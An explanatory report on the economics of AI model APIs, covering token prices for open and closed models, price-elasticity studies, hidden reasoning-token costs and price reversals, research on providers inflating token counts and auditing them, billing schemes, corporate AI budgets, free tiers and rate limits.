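Open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost 87 to 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, and at the end of 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten companies hosting them. This competition should push prices towards the cost of serving. The gap is close to the 85 cents in the dollar that Anthropic had left after serving costs, as one would expect if closed models' prices also have to cover research. But the match may be partly coincidence, since open models may also be smaller and cheaper to run.

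Despite the gap, closed models kept 60 to 75 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter for most of 2025. Open models' share rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses differences users care about, or that users value open models less because of privacy, brand or customer support.

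### Why customers don't pay less

The prices customers paid barely changed even as the price of a given capability fell sharply, because customers bought better models. In 2025, the average OpenRouter customer paid about $1 per million input tokens all year and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same period, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

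Suppose a company pays $2 per million tokens for a model with a quality score of 0.30. A year later, a model with that score costs 50 cents, and a new one that scores 0.45 costs $2. A company that only needs the old quality can pay 75 per cent less per token, while one that upgrades still pays $2. If most companies upgrade, the average price stays near $2 even though the price of a given quality has fallen.

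A developer who stays on the same closed model usually gets none of the market-wide fall in token prices. Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. In the OpenRouter data, a closed model's price changed in only 1.8 per cent of weeks, against 5.5 per cent for open models. New versions also often launch at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

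The flat line for 2025 somewhat overstates what customers paid, because Demirer and colleagues had no record of which tokens came from a cache. In Zhang and colleagues' longer series, the average price paid fell by 17 per cent a year, still far more slowly than the price of a given capability.

### Do price cuts pay for themselves?

People in the industry often argue that cheaper tokens will lead customers to use so many more of them that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument about coal. It requires an elasticity above 1. Three studies, all using OpenRouter data, give very different estimates:

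| Study | Prices compared | Elasticity | Revenue after a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | the same open model at different hosts | 1.11 | up 1.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | different models, adjusted for capability | about 0.7 | down 3.1% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | different models, unadjusted | 0.05 to 0.07 | down about 9.5% |

The lowest estimate is from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They plotted each model's total use against its average cost, found a nearly flat trend line, and concluded that demand is "relatively price-inelastic". But the chart compares different models, so it can't show how a model's use changes when its price does. Expensive models tend to be better, and better models attract more use, which hides the effect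 of price. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, at about $2 per million tokens, was among the most used models, while a small Qwen model at 5 cents had very little use.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. When a host's price was 10 per cent lower relative to its rivals', it handled about 12 per cent more tokens. When they left out controls for differences between models, the estimated elasticity fell from 1.11 to 0.55, which shows that comparing different models can understate the effect of price by about half.

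Demirer and colleagues' estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 0.7 to 1.5, so it doesn't settle whether elasticity is above 1. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The main weakness is that a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, and that gain disappears if they all cut their prices. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect elasticity for the whole market to be well below their figure, and conclude that cheaper tokens don't raise total spending in the short run. Cheaper tokens might do so over several years, since companies take time to work out what to use AI for. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, though better models must account for a good part of that.

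Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticity estimate of 0.7 is probably too low, because they could not find price changes unrelated to a model's quality. The estimate also conflicts with the pricing rule, under which a profit-seeking company would raise its price if elasticity were below 1.

A price cut can reduce gross profit even when the elasticity is above 1, because the extra tokens cost money to serve. Take a company with Anthropic's overall ratio, which spends $15 on serving for every $100 of sales and keeps $85. If it cuts prices by 10 per cent, its old volume brings in $90 and leaves $75. It has to sell 13 per cent more tokens to get back to $85. With an elasticity of 1.11, it sells about 12 per cent more, which is nearly enough. With an elasticity of 0.7, it sells less than 8 per cent more and keeps less than it did before the cut.

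None of the three studies measures what a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would gain by cutting the price of its own closed model. These companies' behaviour suggests they think customers care more about price than the 100-trillion-token study implies, since otherwise they could raise prices.

### Price changes in 2025 and 2026

Rivals do not always answer a low price with price cuts. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, both at about a tenth of the usual price for models of their class. Zhang and colleagues found that other providers' posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after R1 came out. Prices changed more in 2026, in both directions. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of price changes, records most of those in this table. Prices are for input and output, per million tokens:

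| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | cut by about 80% |
| August 10, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | stays at $2 and $10; planned rise to $3 and $15 cancelled |
| October 7, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | cache reads cut from $0.20 to $0.10 |
| December 1, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 |
| January 1, 2027 | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50 |

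OpenAI raised prices mainly by releasing new models. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Later the price at the top of its range fell, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra. The cut to Luna was much larger, at 80 per cent, so OpenAI would need to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from it. If a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 held over so large a change, use would rise about sixfold, but at 0.7 it would only triple. The cut is easier to understand if Luna had become much cheaper to run, or if OpenAI feared losing customers to cheaper rivals.

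Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 at an introductory price and planned to raise it by 50% on September 1. Three weeks before the increase was due, it made the introductory price permanent. Customers who had budgeted for the increase got a lower price than they expected, but the announcement came too late for any who had already switched models to avoid it.

Google also used introductory prices, but it is letting them run out. According to Google Cloud, the Argon and Carbon promotion credited customers with half of what they had spent, so the higher rate was always the underlying price. Google is also raising the charge for storing cached text with the Flash models from 50 cents to $1 per million tokens per hour. It had already raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, after many developers had adopted it, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026. These two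 increases are the main reason Zhang and colleagues found that the use-weighted prices of models already on sale rose by about 11 per cent a year.

### Changing models when the price rises

A developer can limit price risk by moving to a different model. Switching takes one line of code on OpenRouter and usually a little more for a developer who connects directly to a provider. Checking that the new model does the job, and rewriting the prompts if it doesn't, takes more work.

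A company that sends Gemini 4 Carbon 300 million input tokens a month and gets back 50 million output tokens, without caching, paid $1,100 a month at the introductory price and would pay $2,200 from December. Two weeks before the increase, Google released a cheaper model, Neon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the same work would cost $1,650 a month. That is $550 less than Carbon would cost from December, but 50% more than the company paid in November. If testing and rewriting prompts costs $6,000, switching would take about eleven months to pay for itself. A company with a hundred times the usage would recover the cost in a few days. Small customers are therefore likely to accept a price rise that large ones would avoid.

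Evidence on how often developers switch models is mixed. On OpenRouter they switch quickly, especially for programming, where a frontier model's share of tokens halves in nine weeks, though in translation its share doesn't fall in the first year. Many moves are to a newer version from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. On Azure, whose customers are probably larger and more established, about half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others still put more than 90 per cent of their tokens through one model. These figures may understate switching, since a firm that also bought Claude or Gemini elsewhere would look like a single-model customer.

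Easy switching is also a risk to the provider. According to Herrera and Kahn, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay cloud companies for much of its future computing capacity whatever its customers do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut token prices.

Developers can't keep using the same model indefinitely either. Zhang and colleagues found that providers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months and stop serving it after sixteen. Developers who were happy with the old model and its price then have to switch to another and pay what it costs.

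## Why the listed price can mislead: hidden tokens and unpredictable bills

A developer who pays by the token knows the rate in advance but not the number of tokens, which depends mostly on how long the model reasons before it answers.

Suppose two models can answer a customer's question. Model A costs $20 per million output tokens and uses 1,000 of them, so an answer costs 2 cents. Model B costs $5 per million but uses 5,000 tokens, so an answer costs 2.5 cents. If Model A is always right and Model B gets one answer in five wrong, the developer pays 3.1 cents for each correct answer from Model B. That is over 50 per cent more than with Model A, even though Model B's listed price is a quarter of Model A's.

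### Reasoning tokens and default settings

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output, according to a September survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). Each also lets developers choose how much the model reasons, usually through a setting called effort. The setting changes how much the model typically reasons but does not set an exact number of tokens.

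If a developer doesn't set the reasoning effort, the model uses a default, which varies by model. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports several defaults checked in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models used medium effort. Anthropic's documentation listed high effort as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 rejected a request to turn reasoning off. A developer who sends both companies the same request without setting the effort is therefore comparing different amounts of reasoning.

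The provider chooses the default and also earns money on every reasoning token. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, analysed this situation with a model in which reasoning improves accuracy, but by less and less:

accuracy = *D* + *A* × (1 − e^(−*b* × *r*))

Here *r* is the number of reasoning tokens, *D* is the accuracy without any, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* sets how quickly the gains tail off. A customer who values a correct answer at *v*, pays *p* per token and doesn't mind waiting does best with

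*r* = (1 / *b*) × ln(*v* × *A* × *b* / *p*)

or with no reasoning at all if *v* × *A* × *b* is less than *p*.

Suppose tokens cost $20 per million, reasoning can add up to 40 percentage points of accuracy, and *b* is 0.001. A customer who values a correct answer at $1 should buy about 3,000 reasoning tokens for 6 cents. A customer who values it at 5 cents or less should buy none. If the provider sets a default of 8,000 tokens, the extra 5,000 cost the first customer 10 cents and add two percentage points of accuracy, worth 2 cents.

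In the model, customers keep a default like this only if they value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise they change it to the amount that suits them. But Gundogan and colleagues assume that customers know how much reasoning helps with their task, and few developers know this without running tests. The default therefore probably has more influence in practice than in the model.

### When the cheaper model costs more

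*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model with the lower listed price costs more to run. Its May version covers eight reasoning models and 12 tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, coding and multi-step agent work. It defines a model's listed price as the sum of its input and output rates, and compares every pair of models on each task. In 32 per cent of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 80 per cent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but cost 38 per cent more over all the tasks.

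In one example from the March version of the study, GPT-5.2 solved a lottery problem with 1,023 output tokens, 461 of them for reasoning, which cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same answer with 12,335 output tokens, 11,749 of them for reasoning, which cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Gemini's answer cost more because it used 12 times as many tokens, even though its rate was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

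Reasoning tokens caused most of the reversals. When the researchers recalculated the bills for the March version without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. The number of steps also matters with agents. In the May version, one model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same job. The 30-turn conversation priced earlier would have used more than three times as many input tokens if it had run to 60 turns.

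The headline percentage overstates how common the problem is for a buyer choosing between similar models. The March version gives every model's cost on each of nine tasks, and has 55 reversals in 252 comparisons, or 21.8 per cent. Of the 55 reversals, 25 involve Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with reasoning switched off. Another 16 are between models with almost the same listed price, such as $3.50 and $3.60, which few buyers would choose between on price. In the remaining 14, about one comparison in 18, a model with a clearly lower listed price cost more even though both models were reasoning.

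Some of those 14 are very large. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was less than an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's, but it cost twice as much on a set of coding problems and three times as much on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The study's most quoted figure, a 28-fold reversal on MMLU-Pro, is less informative because it compares Gemini 3 Flash, which was reasoning at length, with Haiku 4.5, which was not reasoning at all. Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which was also reasoning.

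Chen and colleagues measured cost but not accuracy, and they did not use prompt caching. A developer with long prompts and short answers would see fewer reversals, because input tokens make up more of the bill. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the rankings are out of date, but providers still bill for reasoning in the same way.

### Asking the same question twice

The cost of the same request to the same model can also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash the same 60 mathematics problems six times each. On average, the longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini.

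Seeing the question beforehand makes the cost of a request only a little easier to predict. The researchers tried to estimate the cost of individual requests to the eight models. Guessing each model's average cost every time gave an average error of 4.0 cents. Taking prompt length into account reduced the error to 3.9 cents, and using the cost of the five most similar past questions reduced it to 3.1 cents.

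For a large customer, much of this variation cancels out. On several tasks, the spread in cost between questions was more than twice the average cost. With a spread of twice the average, the total for 100 independent questions would typically be about 20 per cent away from the forecast, and the total for 10,000 questions about 2 per cent. A small pilot is therefore a poor basis for a budget, and a bigger sample doesn't help if the customers later ask harder questions.

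### Cost per correct answer

Buyers need to know what a useful result costs, which is the total bill, including the cost of wrong answers, divided by the number of successful answers. Moon calculated this in July 2026 for 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Average cost per request | Cost per correct answer | Median request | Most expensive request |
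|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, not set | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.8 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not set | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents | 4.1 cents | 53 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents | 4.2 cents | 59 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, not set | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents | 10.5 cents | $1.99 |

Fable 5 was the only model to solve every problem, and it cost almost nine times as much per correct answer as Terra. Its higher cost would be worthwhile if each avoided mistake saved more than about $2.90. But there were only 30 problems, so a gap of two correct answers could easily be luck.

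Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the two Sonnet rows should describe the same service. Yet requests that explicitly set high effort cost 15 per cent more on average. Moon's statistical test suggests the difference was not due to chance, but a few very expensive requests account for much of the cost, and 30 problems are too few to be sure. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy.

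A cap on output length limits how much a request can cost. At $10 per million output tokens, Moon's limit of 64,000 tokens meant no Sonnet answer could cost much more than 64 cents. But in an earlier trial, some requests reached the limit before producing an answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

### Checking the count

A developer who doubts a bill can look up the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record but can't verify it, because the provider doesn't show the full reasoning. The token count for the visible answer is also hard to check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the text and a total without showing how the model divided the text into tokens.

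The number of tokens billed for the same text can vary even when the provider is honest. Models learn from text that a tokenizer has split in one standard way, but they sometimes write the same words using different tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to translate, spell-check and rephrase short Wikipedia texts, running each prompt 100 times. One model translated a sentence into the same German words twice, using 26 tokens the first time and 28 the second, so the second translation would have cost 7.7 per cent more.

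When a model produced the same German text with different token counts, the version with the most tokens cost up to 15 per cent more than the one with the fewest. The problem was more common in languages such as Turkish and Swahili, where at least 7 per cent of prompts led one GPT model to produce identical answers with different token counts. Chatzi and colleagues propose restricting the model to the standard way of splitting text into tokens, which they call canonical generation. In their tests, this had little effect on quality or speed. It would also let a customer with the provider's tokenizer recount the tokens in the visible text.

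These differences are much smaller than the swings in reasoning, and they arise by accident. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, asked what a dishonest provider could do on purpose. Suppose a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see exactly the same word. The provider's profit is

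(price × tokens reported) − (cost × tokens generated) − cost of finding the false split

so reporting more tokens raises revenue without raising the cost of generating the answer.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, since an odd split would then look suspicious. The researchers proved that finding the longest believable split is computationally hard, but they also wrote a fast program that finds longer believable splits and earned more in extra charges than it cost to run.

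The researchers propose charging by the character instead. If tokens cost $20 per million and average four characters each, the equivalent price would be $5 per million characters, and "Damascus" would cost the same however the provider split it. They proved that any pricing rule that removes the incentive must charge in proportion to the number of characters. The drawback for providers is that they would earn eight times as much from an eight-character token as from a one-character token, though both cost about the same to generate. It also wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't count those characters either.

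Providers can also inflate a bill through work the customer doesn't see. Some services have a model answer a question several times and return the most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) considers a provider that keeps generating answers after an honest provider would have stopped, and charges for the extra answers. Reasoning models write long answers, so even a few extra can add substantially to the bill.

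### Auditing the provider

A follow-up paper, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, proposes an independent auditor. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and has access to the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. From these it can estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write a given answer. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

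new score = old score × (1 + λ × (tokens reported − tokens expected))

where λ sets how strongly each answer counts. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the provider reports half a token too many per answer. The score then grows by 5 per cent with each answer and passes 20 after 62 answers. With an honest provider, the differences average out to zero, and the chance that the score ever passes 20 is at most one in 20. In the experiments, the auditor caught dishonest reporting after fewer than about 70 answers, with a less than 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider.

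The tests used open models and the cheating methods from the earlier paper. A company with a closed model would have to let the auditor see its token probabilities, and it might report honestly only to the auditor. The method also needs the text of an answer, so it can't check hidden reasoning. Other researchers have proposed tests for inflated counts of reasoning tokens.

These papers describe an incentive to overcharge, but they do not identify a commercial provider that has done it; the researchers ran the cheating programs themselves. A provider that wants more money can also raise its price, which is legal and doesn't risk a scandal. Most providers may be honest, but customers have to take the token count on trust, as they do the hours billed by a garage that also decides which repairs a car needs.

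### Paying for the answer instead

A provider could charge a set price per answer that includes the reasoning. It would then have no reason to produce unnecessary tokens, but it would save money by doing too little work. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compared metered billing with a set price per answer in October.

Their model has three parties: a customer, a company that sells access to a model, and a cloud company that runs it. The suppliers can make one or eight attempts at a question. If none of the attempts passes a set of checks, the customer gets no answer but still pays. Feng and Stiller set the fixed price equal to the average metered bill when half the requests get one attempt and half get eight. They then measured quality, cost and waiting time on 106 programming tasks for five versions of open models, and worked out what the suppliers would choose if the model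 company gave half its revenue to the cloud company.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.8 with reasoning off, in the first of three runs. The prices, costs and waiting times come from Feng and Stiller's published formulas.

| | Metered billing | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the suppliers choose | 8 | 1 |
| Correct answers, out of 106 | 69 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 8 |
| No answer | 21 | 48 |
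| Customer pays per request | 9.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Suppliers' cost per request | 3.7 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Customer pays per correct answer | 15 cents | 12 cents |
| Average wait | 59 minutes | 27 minutes |

Under the fixed price, the cloud company receives 2.9 cents a request however many attempts it makes, which covers the cost of one attempt but not eight. Under metered billing, it receives 4.9 cents for eight attempts and makes a profit, but one attempt brings in too little to cover its cost. A single company that owned both the model and the chips would make the same choices.

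Customers are better off with metered billing if the extra correct answers are worth more to them than the extra charges, mistakes and waiting. On these figures, a correct answer has to be worth at least

23 cents + 0.42 × (cost of a wrong answer) + 2.97 × (cost of an hour's wait)

If a correct answer is worth $1 and mistakes and waiting cost nothing, the customer gains 55 cents per request under metered billing and 41 cents under the fixed price. If a wrong answer costs $2, metered billing is better only when a correct answer is worth more than about $1.07, so at $1 the fixed price is slightly better. Waiting raises that threshold much further, to about $89 for a programmer who costs $30 an hour and does nothing else in the meantime.

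Feng and Stiller focus on total welfare, which includes the suppliers' profits. By that measure, the first term is 10 cents instead of 23, because part of the higher metered bill is profit. Between the two thresholds, metered billing creates more value overall but leaves the customer worse off.

The result is a calculation of what suppliers would do and depends on how they divide the revenue. The pattern in the table holds when the cloud company's share is between about 39 and 60 per cent. For another model, Qwen3.5, the suppliers could not make a profit under either pricing rule, so they would not have offered the service.

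Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, suggest making providers compete for each task by bidding a price per question before they see the questions. A platform tends to pick the lowest bidder whose past answers were good enough and pays it roughly what the next-lowest bidder asked. The provider bears the loss if an answer takes more tokens than expected. In simulations with open models, customers sometimes paid less than at fixed token prices, but they could pay more when one provider was much cheaper than its rivals. The system needs many similar questions and a reliable way to mark the answers, so it would suit automatically tested code better than legal advice.

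### Budgets that ran out in 2026

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months, after encouraging employees to use AI as much as possible and ranking them by usage. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor, as an Uber spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg. The Chinese column *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) reports these details and notes that Uber has not disclosed the size of the budget. The limit still allows each employee $18,000 a year per tool, and employees can ask for more.

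Uber then brought its AI spending under control without a fall in use, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in August in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. Total AI spending had been flat since April, and the cost per thousand requests had fallen almost 34 per cent from its peak, according to *优步AI总支出自4月以来保持稳定 千次请求成本较峰值降近34%* (观点新媒体, 2026), a Chinese news report based on a blog post by an Uber engineer. If the peak came after spending levelled off, the number of requests must have grown by about half. Uber's original forecast had probably been wrong about both the number of requests and the tokens each one needed. In August, its technology chief said that the period of maximum token spending was ending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*).

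Another company reportedly received a $500 million bill for Claude because its managers had not set limits for employees. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) repeats the story from TechCrunch, and neither the company's name nor the billing period is public. The amount would be about 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, which is possible but would be remarkable for one customer's mistake.

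A large bill can still be good value. TechCrunch also reported figures from Jellyfish, a company that tracks software teams, showing that the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others but used ten times as many tokens. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month and uses $150 of tokens. Spending $1,500 on tokens to get twice the work done would cut the cost of each piece of work by almost half. This assumes the tokens caused the extra output, but developers who were already more productive may use AI more.

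## Free tiers, rate limits and prepaid credit

Uber limited its employees' spending only after the year's budget had run out, but providers set low limits on new developer accounts from the first day. Developers often begin with free requests, then buy a few dollars of credit, and eventually spend thousands a month if their product succeeds. The provider limits their usage at each stage.

### Google's free tier

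Of the three large companies, Google comes closest to offering developers a full free tier. In August 2026, it charged nothing for input or output tokens on its Flash and Flash-Lite models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which cost paying customers $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Two models for live speech were also free. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the image and video models were available only to paying customers.

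Google limits free use by counting requests and tokens. It used to print the quotas for each model in its documentation, but by July 2026 Google referred developers to AI Studio, its website for testing prompts, where they can look up the limits on their own account. It also warned that the limits are not guaranteed. An older set of quotas, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, survives in *Reached the Rate Limit AGAIN*, a thread on Google's developer forum:

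| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Free tier | First paid tier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per minute | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests per day | 250 | 10,000 |

A free user sending ten requests a minute reached the daily limit of 250 in 25 minutes. At the August price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 250 requests with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost a paying customer 84 cents a day, or about $25 a month. That quota is plenty for building a prototype but too small for most products, since 50 visitors who ask five questions each would use it up.

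### Tokens in exchange for data

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow the company to use free users' prompts and the model's answers to improve its products and machine learning technology, and allow human reviewers to read them. The 2025 version made an exception for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google does not use paying customers' content to improve its products.

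A developer can leave these terms cheaply. Google's *Billing* lists a minimum first payment of $10 for a prepaid account. Once a developer enables billing on one project, Google also applies the paid data terms to their prompts in AI Studio, even though AI Studio can stay free. The free tier isn't really an option for anyone handling clients' documents, so their entry price is $10.

OpenAI doesn't train on API customers' data by default, but it gives free tokens to some customers who agree to share their data. According to OpenAI, the offer began in December 2024 with up to 11 million tokens a day and was due to end in February 2025. OpenAI extended it to April 2025 and then, in *Good News! Extended*, indefinitely, promising 30 days' notice before ending it.

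By September 2026 the offer covered models up to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes daily allowances of 1 million tokens for larger models and 10 million for smaller ones. Customers in the lowest two paid tiers get a quarter of each. Customers must also have a positive account balance, so the offer is a discount for people who already pay. If a request would take the day's total over the allowance, OpenAI charges for the whole request. For example, a developer with the 1 million allowance who has used 975,000 tokens and sends a request of 30,000 pays for all 30,000, although only 5,000 exceed the allowance.

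OpenAI gives bigger customers a larger allowance, which suggests that it wants data from working products more than from newcomers' experiments. A developer who takes the offer must have the right to share whatever users type with OpenAI, but many companies promise their users not to share it.

### Credits that run out

Google Cloud gives new customers a $300 Welcome credit that lasts 90 days. Since March 2026, new customers have not been able to spend it on the Gemini API, though those who received it earlier could use up their remaining credit.

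Cloud companies also give promotional credit to start-ups and other groups. Google accepts some of this credit for the Gemini API, but customers on prepaid billing must buy credit before they can use it. Google uses the promotional credit before the purchased credit but stops if the purchased balance falls to zero, so a start-up can lose service while it still has thousands of dollars in promotional credit.

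| Offer | What the developer gets | Main condition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, free tier | Flash and Flash-Lite models, within quotas | Google may use the content | No end date, but quotas can change |
| Google Cloud, Welcome credit | $300 | First billing account; not valid for the Gemini API | 90 days |
| OpenAI, shared data | 250,000 or 1 million tokens a day on larger models; 2.5 or 10 million on smaller ones | Eligible accounts that share data and have a positive balance | Until OpenAI gives 30 days' notice |
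| Anthropic, monthly credits | API credit, $500 a month on a Team plan | A paid Max, Ultra or Team subscription | Monthly, with the plan |

Anthropic added its credits on October 7, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The credits go to subscribers, so they do little for a developer who wants to try Claude before paying.

### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps requests or tokens over a set period, usually a minute or a day, and a developer has to stay under every limit at once. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of an account limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Sending twenty 100-token requests in a minute would reach the request limit while using only 2,000 tokens.

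When a program exceeds a rate limit, the provider returns a 429 error. The usual remedy is to wait, try again, and lengthen the wait after each failure. OpenAI advises adding a random delay too, so that programs don't all retry at once. Failed attempts count towards OpenAI's limit, so resending continuously can keep a program over it.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "token bucket", which refills continuously instead of resetting at the start of each minute. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so sending all 60 at once can trigger errors even if the program sends nothing else that minute.

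The companies also count tokens differently. OpenAI counts each request as its estimated size or the maximum answer length the developer has set, whichever is larger. New customers can send GPT-6.2 Astra up to 1 million tokens a minute. A developer who sets a maximum of 64,000 tokens can therefore make 15 requests a minute, however short the answers are. Lowering the maximum to 2,000 allows 500 requests a minute, if the prompts are no longer than 2,000 tokens.

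For its rate limits, Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model actually writes and excludes input read from the cache. The 30-turn engineering assistant priced earlier sends an average of 50,500 input tokens per turn, of which only 2,650 are new. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 2 million input tokens a minute on Opus 5.5, which is enough for about 750 of these turns with caching and 40 without.

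Requests can fail even when a customer stays under the limits. OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic can grow, and advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to the 40 million that its top tier allows takes more than two hours. A product that gains many users at once, for example after appearing on television, may get errors during that time.

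### Rationing without a price

Paying developers stop sending requests when the next answer is worth less than it costs. Free use has no price to limit it, so providers set quotas to keep it from growing until it uses all the available computing capacity.

Suppose someone wants to summarise a million old documents, each taking 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. On Gemini 3.7 Flash at the August price, the job would cost $3,375, or half that in a batch. Few people would pay that much out of curiosity. If the model were free, the job would be worth doing as long as the summaries had any value, though it would occupy the invented $40-an-hour server described earlier for about 58 hours, even at full capacity. A quota of 250 requests a day would stretch the job to 11 years.

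The quota protects the server, but it ignores how much each request matters. A hospital's urgent question and a student's joke each use one request, and the hospital cannot get more than 250, however much it values them. Prices allocate requests by what people will pay, which is also imperfect, but they let the hospital buy more. That is one reason for a provider to keep a free quota small and the first paid tier much larger. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, moving to the paid tier multiplied the daily allowance by 40.

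Providers also set rate limits for paying customers, because list prices don't rise to hold back demand when the chips are busy. Subscribers face limits too, because an extra request costs them nothing under a flat monthly fee.

### Moving up the tiers

The companies sort customers into usage tiers, and each successive tier has higher rate limits and a higher monthly spending cap. The thresholds below for OpenAI and Anthropic are from late November 2026, and Google's are from August.

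| Company and tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |
| Google Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 |
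| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Google counts spending on all its cloud services toward a customer's tier, so a company that already rents servers from it may reach the top tier without having used Gemini.

Tier thresholds have come down. The highest of OpenAI's five tiers required $1,000 in September 2025, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025). Google's second tier required more than $250 in July 2025, according to Google, and now requires $100.

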